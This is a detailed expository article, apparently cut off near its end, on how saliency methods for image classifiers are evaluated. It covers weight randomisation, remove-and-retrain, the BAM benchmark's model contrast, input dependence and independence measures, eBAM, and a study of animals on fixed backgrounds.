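# Testing saliency methods with features injected into images, and the problem of cropped foregrounds

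## Saliency maps and why they are hard to check

A saliency method scores every pixel of an image by its importance to the output of an image classifier. The scores form a saliency map, which people usually view as a heatmap laid over the image. A developer might use one to find out whether a network recognises a tumour by the tumour itself or by a mark that the scanner left in the corner. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on, so there is no correct answer to compare the map with. From 2019 onward, several research groups addressed this by adding a feature to images at a place they chose, training a network on the altered images, and checking whether saliency methods marked that place.

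An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. A classifier for zebras, cabs and cucumbers returns three logits, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities that add up to one. The classifiers in this field are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the scores fit the labels of the training images. The scores don't show which pixels mattered.

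### The methods that recur

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes the classifier as a function S from an image x to its class scores. The simplest method takes the gradient of one class score, ∂S/∂x, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Gradient times input multiplies this by the pixel's value, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. SmoothGrad averages the maps computed from N noisy copies of the image: (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ), where E is the underlying method and gᵢ is the random noise added to copy i.

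The plain gradient can miss an important feature that has already pushed the class score as high as it will go, because a small change to the feature then has no effect on the score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by integrating the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image x̄, typically black, to the real image x: (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα. The resulting scores add up to the class score of the image minus that of the baseline.

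Guided backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the image, but sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of small grids Aᵏ, each showing where some pattern occurs in the image. It multiplies each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, then adds the grids and sets negative values to zero, which gives ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The result is a coarse blob when enlarged to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this blob by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

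Other methods treat the network as a black box and alter the image. Occlusion covers one patch after another with a neutral colour and records how far the class score falls. LIME divides the image into segments, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are visible. The coefficients of that model are the importance scores. SHAP approximates the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the change in the score when a feature is added to those already present, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added.

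### A model with three pixels

Saliency methods can disagree even when all of them work correctly. For example, a linear model might compute one class score from three pixels as f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. For an image with brightness values 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, the score is 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.2.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
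| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The gradient ranks pixel 1 first and pixel 3 last, and gradient times input reverses the order. The gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, and brightening pixel 1 raises the score fastest. Gradient times input measures how much each pixel contributes to the current score, compared with a black pixel in its place. Pixel 1 contributes little because it is already nearly black.

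The remaining methods each match one of the two. SmoothGrad applied to the gradient gives the gradient again, since a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and so does occlusion with black. (Adebayo and colleagues' derivation for Integrated Gradients has a stray factor of one half, which changes no ranking.) With a white baseline, Integrated Gradients gives −3.6, −1.2 and 0, because pixel 3 is already white and so matches the baseline. More than one ranking is defensible even when the whole model is known, so a benchmark needs a definition of "important" before it can show that a map is wrong.

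### Plausible maps and human annotations

It is hard to tell from a real network's weights which features it uses, so people have tended to judge saliency maps by eye. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the pasture they stand on. A correct map would highlight the grass, but someone judging by eye would think it was broken and would accept an incorrect map that outlines the cow.

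A map's resemblance to the object can also come from the image alone. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of several methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training data. They looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. The researchers explained this for a small network with a single 3×3 filter followed by ReLU units and a sum. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. The pattern of active units is constant within an even patch of the image and changes at an edge, so outlines appear in the map even when the filter is random. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map for the class "bird" can easily mistake it for an explanation.

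Asking people to mark the relevant region beforehand makes the comparison quantitative but leaves the same gap. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight image collections with reference regions. Human annotators marked some of these regions, while the pet, action and object collections use the outline of the foreground in place of an annotator's marking. The benchmark measures a map's "alignment" with these regions separately from its "faithfulness", the degree to which the map reflects what the model does. One alignment measure is overlap, the area common to the map's region and the annotated region divided by the total area the two cover. The faithfulness measure, insertion, starts with a blank image, adds the real pixels in the order of their scores and averages the probability of the class as they are added.

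On photographs of men and women, with a ResNet-18 network, Integrated Gradients had the best overlap with human annotations of six methods (0.344) but the worst insertion value (0.363, against 0.845 for RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image). Neither result shows whether its maps are correct. Insertion shares problems with the removal tests described later, and an annotation records where a person would look, which may differ from what the network uses. If the network told men from women by the room around them, a correct map would mark the room and overlap poorly with the annotation.

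### Randomising the weights

Two checks that need no annotations were already in use when the first injected-feature benchmarks appeared. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map of what a network has learned must change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output end to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

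The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as layers were randomized, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced the same maps however many layers were random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The rank correlation of their signed scores with the original dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the shape of the bird in the test image remained visible for several more stages. This is because both methods multiply by the input, so the image shows up in the map whatever the gradient is.

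This check can only disqualify a method, since a map that changes with the weights may still mark the wrong pixels. Whether a method fails also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation marked whichever object determined the label. Its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient.

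In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) ran the randomisation test on eight ordinary datasets. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on all eight. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, passed on MNIST and failed on other datasets. They also collect two further objections to the test from the literature. The most active channels of a partly randomised network still dominate its output, and the similarity measures favour noisy maps because noise doesn't resemble other maps. Guided backpropagation's failure on everyday images is thus well established, but it is much less clear that it fails because it ignores what the network has learned, given how it behaved on the two-object images.

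### Removing the highest-scored pixels

The other check is older. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) perturbed the regions that a map scores highest, in descending order, and measured how quickly the network's score for the class fell. A steep fall counts in favour of the map. The procedure takes little compute and needs no labels.

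The weakness of this test is that an image with pixels removed is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network saw in training, and the score may collapse for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test photographs correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy was 0.5%. A network of the same design that they trained from scratch on images damaged in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the first network failed because it had not been trained on damaged ones.

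Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The experimenter computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and records their accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the method is supposed to be. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of saliency methods this way on three large image collections, with five training runs each. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages several noisy maps, did worse than the single maps. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares those maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

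Retraining creates a different problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The network being tested is no longer the one whose saliency map is being evaluated. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. They argue that it measures which pixels are informative in the data, while a saliency method is supposed to identify which pixels a particular model used. They add that the new network can infer the class from the shape of the removed area.

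The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining can also illustrate the objection. Each data point has 16 values, which share a common noise term, and four of them also depend on the label. Removing the other twelve values first quickly lowered the accuracy of the fixed linear model, while a retrained model lost no accuracy until some of the four were removed too. Hooker and colleagues attribute the early drop to a flaw in testing without retraining. But a linear model fitted to such data can use the twelve values to subtract the shared noise from the four, and it then depends on all 16.

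ROAR also seems to give blurry maps better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, in which Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps slightly outperformed the others. The paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a later variant, ROAD.

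*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed reassessment, points out that removing pixels from the highest score downward leaves all negatively scored pixels in place, and that these often lie on the object. With softmax, for example, if a pixel raises the score of the object's class by 0.1 and the scores of all other classes by 0.5, the probability of the object's class falls, and the pixel gets a negative score although it belongs to the object. A retrained network can then recognise the object from the remaining pixels, so the method is rated poorly even though it scored those pixels correctly.

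Their remedy is to keep the highest-scored pixels, remove the rest, and retrain or fine-tune the network. In the version that needs the least computation, they adjust only the final classification layer, so that the network stays close to the one under study. When they used ROAR to remove 90% of the pixels from images in three small datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients ranked below random choice, as in the original study. When they kept the highest-scored 10% instead, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

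Some caution is needed because Cai and colleagues expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would win, and they count the test's agreement with that expectation as evidence for the test. Still, Integrated Gradients can score poorly on it. On ImageNet, the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing the highest-scored pixels was 21.5 for Integrated Gradients with a ResNet-50 network and only 3.3 with a Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture. One explanation they offer is cancellation, as in the function (x₁ − x₂)². Its gradient is zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

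A method's ranking on one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will rank on another test or dataset. Gevaert and colleagues found low correlations between most of the measures they compared. They also compared DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs much less computation. DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images under most measures, but DeepLIFT did better on most MNIST digits under almost all of them.

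Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such criterion is sufficiency, which is whether the marked part of the input alone supports the prediction. Another is comprehensiveness, which is whether the prediction weakens when that part is removed. If an input contains the same evidence twice, an explanation that marks only one copy does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. They conclude that the choice of criterion has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation, and that more measurement will not justify it.

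### Injecting a known feature

A researcher who controls the training images can decide beforehand what there is for a saliency map to find. An early example is the experiment with captioned photographs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

TCAV measures how sensitive a network's score for a class is to a concept that the user defines by examples. For the concept "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and feeds both to the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a layer l. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For each zebra image, the product ∇h · v, where h is the zebra score as a function of the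 activations in layer l, is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images with a positive product. Since any random set of images also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

TCAV gives one number for a class and a concept, whereas a saliency map gives one number for each pixel of one image. TCAV can therefore handle concepts that have no specific location in the image, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, but it cannot highlight a region.

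To compare the two approaches, Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote the class name at the bottom of each. They trained four networks on versions of this set, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network, starting at zero. A network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, where accuracy would stay high if the network had used the photograph. For cabs, it stayed high in all four networks, including the one trained with only correct captions. For cucumbers, the networks relied on the caption in some cases and on the photograph in others. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

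Then they showed 50 people recruited online saliency maps from two methods, for the networks trained with 0% and 100% random captions. Each participant rated on a ten-point scale how important the photograph and the caption had been to the network. Participants picked the more important of the two in 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs with correct captions, they judged the caption more important, though the network had hardly needed it.

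The 52% figure depends on both the maps and the people reading them, so it doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or just hard to read. The reference, accuracy on images without captions, was also approximate. It shows what a network generally relies on across a class, but it can't establish what determined the prediction for any single image. In addition, images without captions are unusual inputs for a network trained only on captioned photographs.

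A benchmark with injected features must meet three conditions. First, the model must actually use the feature. The cab classifier relied on the photograph even when the caption always named the correct class, so a saliency map that did not highlight the caption would have been correct. Second, the feature's location must be known to the pixel if software is to score the maps in place of 50 volunteers. A line of text at the bottom edge has such a location, but a concept such as "striped" does not. Third, nothing outside that location may give away the feature or the label. A photograph of a cab, for example, indicates the class as clearly as the caption does. If the surroundings contain such information, the network may use them, and a map that correctly highlights them will lose points.

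## 2019: objects pasted into scenes

In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark from photographs of places with an object pasted into each, such as a dog in a bedroom. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the place, then checked whether saliency methods gave the object more importance for the first network than for the second. They knew which pixels belonged to the pasted object, so they could score the saliency maps with a formula, whereas Kim's earlier experiment with captioned photographs had relied on volunteers. The revised paper, its software and later papers call the benchmark BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods).

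### Building the images

The objects come from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have traced the outline of each object. The scenes come from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs of types of places, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Yang and Kim picked ten classes from each collection. They cut out the objects, scaled them to between a third and a half of the scene image, and pasted each one at a random position. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairings of object class and scene class. Some of the images look unnatural, but Yang and Kim consider this harmless because the object only has to mark a known region.

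Every image has an object label and a scene label, so a dog in a bedroom is labeled "dog" for the object model and "bedroom" for the scene model. Both models are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and Yang and Kim fine-tuned all their layers on the new images. The *BAM* page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists 90,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

Because objects and scenes are paired evenly, the object in a picture doesn't help the scene model identify the scene. Dogs appear as often in bedrooms as in bamboo forests, so the chance that a picture shows a bedroom is one in ten for any object. For the same reason, the scene doesn't help the object model identify the object. Yang and Kim use the term "common feature" for an object that appears throughout one or more classes.

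A network may still respond to features that don't help with its task. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so the scene model could probably tell dogs apart before it was trained on scenes. That training didn't reward the ability, but it also did little to remove it. An experiment is therefore needed to test whether the scene model ignores dogs.

### Checking what the models use

Yang and Kim tested both models on images with either the object or the scene missing. They removed the scene by filling the background with grey, and the object by using the original photograph of the scene.

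| Test images | Accuracy of the object model | Accuracy of the scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene together | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene alone | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Removing the part of the image that a model should ignore hardly affected its accuracy, and more than 98% of its correct predictions stayed correct. Yang and Kim also compared the outputs with and without that part using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The median divergence was about 8 × 10⁻⁸ where the predicted class stayed the same. In the few images where the class changed, the median was 2.2 for the object model and 1.0 for the scene model. The pasted object had a large effect on these few images, perhaps because it covered something that identified the scene.

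The two accuracies near 10% confirm that objects and scenes are paired evenly, but they don't show what the network uses. An empty bedroom gives no information about which of the ten objects the experimenters had pasted into it, so any network would score about 10% there, even one that relied heavily on scenes. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also object that such test images are out-of-distribution and that the surroundings of a cropped object reveal its outline.

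### Why the claims are relative

The title of the paper's first version refers to "ground truth", but the revised title refers to "relative feature importance", which fits the tests better. For their measures, Yang and Kim assume that the object matters more to the object model than to the scene model, and that within the scene model it matters less than the piece of scenery it covers. They do not assume that any single pixel has a correct score.

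Yang and Kim rejected the direct test of checking that a map gives the object a score near zero in the scene model, because a method that returned zero for every pixel of every image would pass. Scores from different methods are also on different scales, so 0.3 may be high for one and low for another. Comparing a method with itself, on two models or two images, avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

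The relative approach also avoids the removal tests' assumption that an image has one set of important pixels whose removal lowers accuracy. This may not hold when an image contains the same evidence twice. BAM requires no claim about individual pixels. It also takes less computation than remove and retrain, since the same few trained models can be used to test every saliency method.

Later users of BAM have not always kept to the relative claim. The 2021 paper *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* treats it as a test of correctness. The paper shows several methods' maps for one test image and finds most of them reasonable, but this is the kind of judgement by eye that the benchmark was supposed to replace.

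Yang and Kim also limit themselves to false positives, meaning features that a method marks as important although removing them would not change the prediction. This helps because an experimenter can make a feature unimportant much more easily than important. An object that appears equally often in every class doesn't help the network tell the classes apart, whereas the network may not use even a perfectly predictive feature, as happened with the cab captions. False positives are also likely to mislead people, who will believe the network relies on a dog if the map highlights one.

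Because of this focus, they count only positive attribution scores. They also use only correctly classified images, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the saliency method. But a method can leave out most of what the scene model relies on without scoring lower. If the scene model recognised bedrooms by their beds and windows, a map that marked only the bed would score as well as one that marked both.

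### Dogs in some scenes and not in others

An object can also appear in only some of the scene classes. Yang and Kim call the share of classes that contain an object its commonality, k. With k = 0.1, they added dogs only to bamboo forests, so any scene with an added dog was a bamboo forest. With k = 0.5, dogs appeared in five of the ten scene classes, and with k = 1.0 in all of them. They trained one scene model for each of the ten values of k. They expected that as k increased, the dog would matter less for recognising a bamboo forest and a good saliency method would give it a lower score.

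To check this, they tested each model on bamboo forests with and without the dog. The difference in accuracy shows how much the model depended on the dog.

| Commonality k | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The drop stays between 14 and 21 points up to k = 0.6 and is close to zero from k = 0.7 onward. This is a step, with little sign of the expected gradual decline. The largest drop isn't at k = 0.1, where the dog is most informative. The variation before the step may be chance. According to PyPI, the released software includes 100 bamboo forest photographs, and an accuracy of 78% on a set of that size has a standard error of about four points.

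Probability alone does not explain the step. If dogs appear in n of the ten scenes, a picture with a dog has a 1-in-n chance of being a bamboo forest. The chance is 100% for one scene, one in six for six and one in seven for seven, so it barely changes between k = 0.6 and k = 0.7. In the released models, the remaining scene classes contain no pasted objects, so a missing dog rules out a bamboo forest for every k below 1.0. A network that used every clue would therefore still make mistakes on bamboo forests without dogs at k = 0.9. With only one model for each k, the step may be due to random variation in training.

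Even at k = 0.1, the model recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without their dogs, so it had learned the scenery even though the dog alone would have been enough to identify the class. For most individual images, it is therefore unclear how much importance a correct saliency map should give the dog.

### The model contrast score

All three of BAM's measures start from the average score that a saliency map gives to the object's pixels. For a model f and an image x, let e(f, x) be the map and I_c a mask that is 1 on the pixels of object c and 0 elsewhere. The average is

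g_c(f, x) = (1 / Σ I_c) · Σ e(f, x) ⊙ I_c.

G_c(f, X) is the mean of g_c over all correctly classified images in a set X. The model contrast score (MCS) subtracts this mean for a model f₂ that should ignore the object from the mean for a model f₁ that should use it:

MCS = G_c(f₁, X) − G_c(f₂, X).

Suppose a dog covers four pixels. The map for the object model gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.75. The map for the scene model gives them 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.15. If this were the only image, the MCS would be the difference, 0.60. A higher MCS is better. A method scores zero if its maps are zero everywhere, or if they outline the dog equally strongly for both models.

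The subtraction does not remove differences in scale. If another method gave half these scores, its MCS would be 0.30, although it separated the two models equally well. Rescaling every map so that its highest value is 1 helps only partly, because a blurry map then has high values over a large area, while a speckled map has a few bright pixels among many dark ones and so a low average.

Yang and Kim computed the MCS on 10,000 images for eight saliency methods: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. They also included TCAV, subtracting the scene model's TCAV score for "dog" from the object model's. They defined the concept with 100 images with dogs and 100 scenes without objects.

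TCAV had the highest MCS, followed closely by Grad-CAM and then SmoothGrad. The order held when the objects varied in size and position. TCAV's lead over Grad-CAM means little, because a TCAV score is a fraction of images and a Grad-CAM score is an average brightness. In the first version of the paper, replacing "dog" with random concepts also gave TCAV a contrast of −0.3, when a value near zero would be expected.

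Guided backpropagation's maps changed very little between models that used the dog and models that did not, and the dog's edges stayed visible throughout the commonality series. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, but the new evidence is stronger in one way, because both of BAM's models are accurate, trained networks. The odd behaviour of a partly randomised network therefore cannot explain why the maps are similar.

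For the commonality series, Yang and Kim computed the MCS between each model and the model with k = 1.0, then calculated the Pearson correlation between these scores and the drops in accuracy. This correlation is 1 when one series is an increasing linear function of the other. TCAV had the highest correlation, followed closely by Grad-CAM.

The step in the drops makes these correlations hard to interpret. Suppose the drop were 18 points for the first six models and zero for the last four. A method whose score for the dog fell by the same amount from each model to the next would not show the step but would still reach a correlation of 0.85. A method whose score fell from 0.31 to 0.30 at the step and was otherwise constant would reach 1.0, though no viewer could see the change in a heatmap. A high correlation therefore shows that a method's scores distinguish models that depend on the dog from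 models that don't. It is poor evidence that the scores track ten degrees of importance, since the models did not have ten distinguishable degrees.

### The input dependence rate

The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene model. It compares the score of a region when the object covers it with the score of the same region in the original scene:

IDR = (1 / |X_cf|) · Σ 1[g_c(f, x_cf) < g_c(f, x_¬cf)].

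Here x_cf is an image with the common feature, x_¬cf is the same scene without it, and 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A piece of bedroom should be more useful to the scene model than the dog in front of it, so the region's score should be lower when the dog is there. The IDR is the share of images in which the score is lower, and 1 − IDR is the false positive rate.

| Invented pair | Region with dog | Region without dog | Correct order? |
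|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | no |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | yes |

In this example the IDR is 75% and the false positive rate is 25%. The measure depends only on which number is larger, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. A region chosen at random has an IDR of about 50%.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient produced the fewest false positives in Yang and Kim's tests, which covered ten sets of 100 image pairs. They point out that the gradient also takes the least computation of the methods and that many of the others build on it. The gradient did much worse in Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test.

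However, even a perfect method might not reach 100%. If the dog covers a stretch of blank wall that the scene model also ignores, a correct map would give that region a score near zero both with and without the dog, and chance would decide which score was higher. The IDR also counts the smallest difference as a full success or failure. It is more useful for comparing methods on the same images than for estimating how often their maps mislead people.

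### The input independence rate

In the input independence rate (IIR), the injected feature is a patch that looks like a dog but leaves the output of a particular model almost unchanged. The patch δ minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η₁‖δ‖² + R.

The first term keeps the model's logits close to their original values. The second rewards a large change to the image, since otherwise the best solution would be to leave the image unchanged. R penalises impossible pixel values and changes outside the chosen region. Yang and Kim started from a picture of a dog and adjusted it step by step along the gradient. In their example, the squared change in the logits is 0.2, though the dog is clearly visible.

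They then compared the region's average score before and after adding the patch. The IIR is the share of images in which the relative change stays below a threshold t:

IIR = (1 / |X|) · Σ 1[ |g_c(f, x + δ) − g_c(f, x)| / g_c(f, x) < t ].

They set t to 10% after judging by eye when a difference became noticeable. If a region's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.43, it has changed by 7.5%, so the method passes on that image. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 is 25%, so the method fails. A rise from 0.05 to 0.06 is 20%, so it also counts as a failure, though both values are low.

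The expectation differs from the IDR's because the two dogs are irrelevant for different reasons. A common feature is irrelevant because training has made the model insensitive to it, so its score should be low. The optimised patch changes the image in a way that happens not to affect an already trained model, so the region's score should not change.

Most of the methods failed this test. The methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient scored the region much higher in over 80% of the images once it contained the functionless dog. The dog stood out in the maps of Integrated Gradients, its smoothed version, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Yang and Kim conclude that the common practice of multiplying a map by the input image is questionable.

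A model with two input pixels shows why this conclusion is too strong. Let the model's output be f(x) = x₁ − x₂, and let both pixels have a brightness of 0.2. The output is 0, and it stays at 0 when a patch brightens both pixels by 0.5. Gradient times input gives attributions of 0.2 and −0.2 before the patch, and 0.7 and −0.7 after it. If only positive values are counted, the region's average rises from 0.10 to 0.35, so the method fails the test. Yet its attributions are accurate, because the first pixel now adds 0.7 to the output and the second subtracts 0.7. The patch as a whole has no effect because the effects of its pixels cancel.

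The gradient of this model is 1 and −1 for every image, so it passes. It would also pass if the patch brightened only the first pixel and raised the score by 0.5. In a real network the gradient varies with the image, but the example shows that a method can do well on the IIR by being insensitive to the image. The optimisation searches for combinations of pixels whose contributions cancel, which disadvantages methods that report each pixel's contribution. The failures in over 80% of images are therefore good evidence that these maps can mislead a viewer about the dog as a whole, but weaker evidence that the individual scores are wrong.

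### Does failing an easy test predict failing harder ones?

Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method that does well on images with pasted dogs may still fail on ordinary photographs. They argue that BAM is still useful because it is simpler than real applications, so a method that fails on it will probably fail on harder tasks too.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) ran something close to a test of this argument in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. They considered ten objects and ten scenes too few, so they built a larger version, eBAM, with 53 object classes, 100 scene classes and about 2.6 million training images. Many of the objects they cut out of MSCOCO were unrecognisable scraps, so they kept only those that an object detector could identify. They also discarded scenes that already contained an object the detector could identify. They then trained ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older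 and simpler network design, and tested five methods that pass signals backward through the network.

The table shows four of these methods. The first two columns of numbers give the average score of the object's pixels in each of the two models. The next two give the difference between these averages, which is the MCS, and their ratio, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. The last column gives the false positive rate. Li and colleagues call this rate IDR, so a lower IDR is better in their results.

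| Method and network | Object model | Scene model | Difference (MCS) | Quotient | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ResNet-50 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 0.5% |
| Guided backpropagation, ResNet-50 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 20.1% |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 11.2% |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 9.0% |
| Gradient, VGG16 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 5.8 | 0.6% |
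| Guided backpropagation, VGG16 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 6.7 | 2.7% |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 2.5 | 12.4% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.436 | 0.114 | 0.320 | 3.8 | 19.6% |

With ResNet-50, the network that BAM uses, guided backpropagation again separates the two models least, whether they are compared by difference or by quotient. Its failure carried over to a larger and more varied set of images, as the easy-test argument predicts. The argument doesn't hold when the network changes to VGG16, where guided backpropagation has the highest quotient of the four methods and only 2.7% false positives. A developer who had rejected it because of BAM would have rejected one of the better methods for that network.

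Grad-CAM's lead on the MCS depends largely on scale. It gives the object far higher scores than the other methods do, even in the scene model, where the object should not matter. When the two models' scores are divided instead of subtracted, Grad-CAM falls behind the gradient on both networks. Li and colleagues call its high MCS unfair and propose a measure that compares the share of the map's total score that lies on the object in each model. On that measure, Grad-CAM came last of the five methods with ResNet-50 and second with VGG16. They attribute the difference between the networks to resolution, because Grad-CAM's grid is 7 × 7 in ResNet-50 and 14 × 14 in VGG16, and a coarse map extends past the edge of the object. The fifth method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, subtracts the evidence for all other classes from the evidence for the class in question. It came first on this measure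 with both networks but also had the most false positives on both.

The gradient's low rate of false positives carried over best, at 0.5% and 0.6%. Li and colleagues saw other rankings change even between networks of the same design trained with different settings, and they doubt that a ranking from BAM or eBAM applies to other datasets.

The easy-test argument also assumes that tests can be ranked by difficulty. Pasted objects have hard, artificial edges, which make them easy for a network to find but may especially mislead a method that highlights edges. Guided backpropagation did well on Yona and Greenfeld's images of a digit beside a shape, although that test has almost the same design as BAM's comparison of two models. The argument survives if their images are even easier than BAM's, but nobody had ranked the two tests before seeing the results, and a ranking made afterwards could fit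 any outcome.

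## 2020: birds and dogs on fixed backgrounds

BAM only compares the importance of a region between two models or two images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, specified what a correct saliency map should look like. They trained a network on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest, and argued that a correct map should mark the background and leave the animal blank. The experiment was part of a larger study of whether saliency methods help developers find faults in a model, such as reliance on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the class.

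### What the network learned

The dogs come from the Oxford collection of cat and dog photographs and the birds from a Caltech-UCSD collection. Both include outlines of the animals, which made it possible to replace the backgrounds. Of the 5,000 images of each animal, 4,300 went into training. The network was small, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. When Adebayo and colleagues trained it on the unaltered photographs, it classified 94% of the test images correctly.

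They then placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, and trained the same kind of network on these images. When they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, it assigned 97% of them to the class paired with that background in training. Its accuracy was also 97% when the animals were present.

This is good evidence that the network could recognise the classes from the scenery. It doesn't show that the network ignored the animals, which would have to be true for a saliency map to be right to leave them blank. A network that had learned to recognise both bamboo and dogs could do just as well on an empty forest. Photographs of dogs in the sky would have been more informative, because the animal and the background would then have indicated different classes. Zhou and colleagues later trained a model on this dataset and found it accurate on both the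 animals alone and the backgrounds alone. The outline of a cut-out animal poses a further problem.

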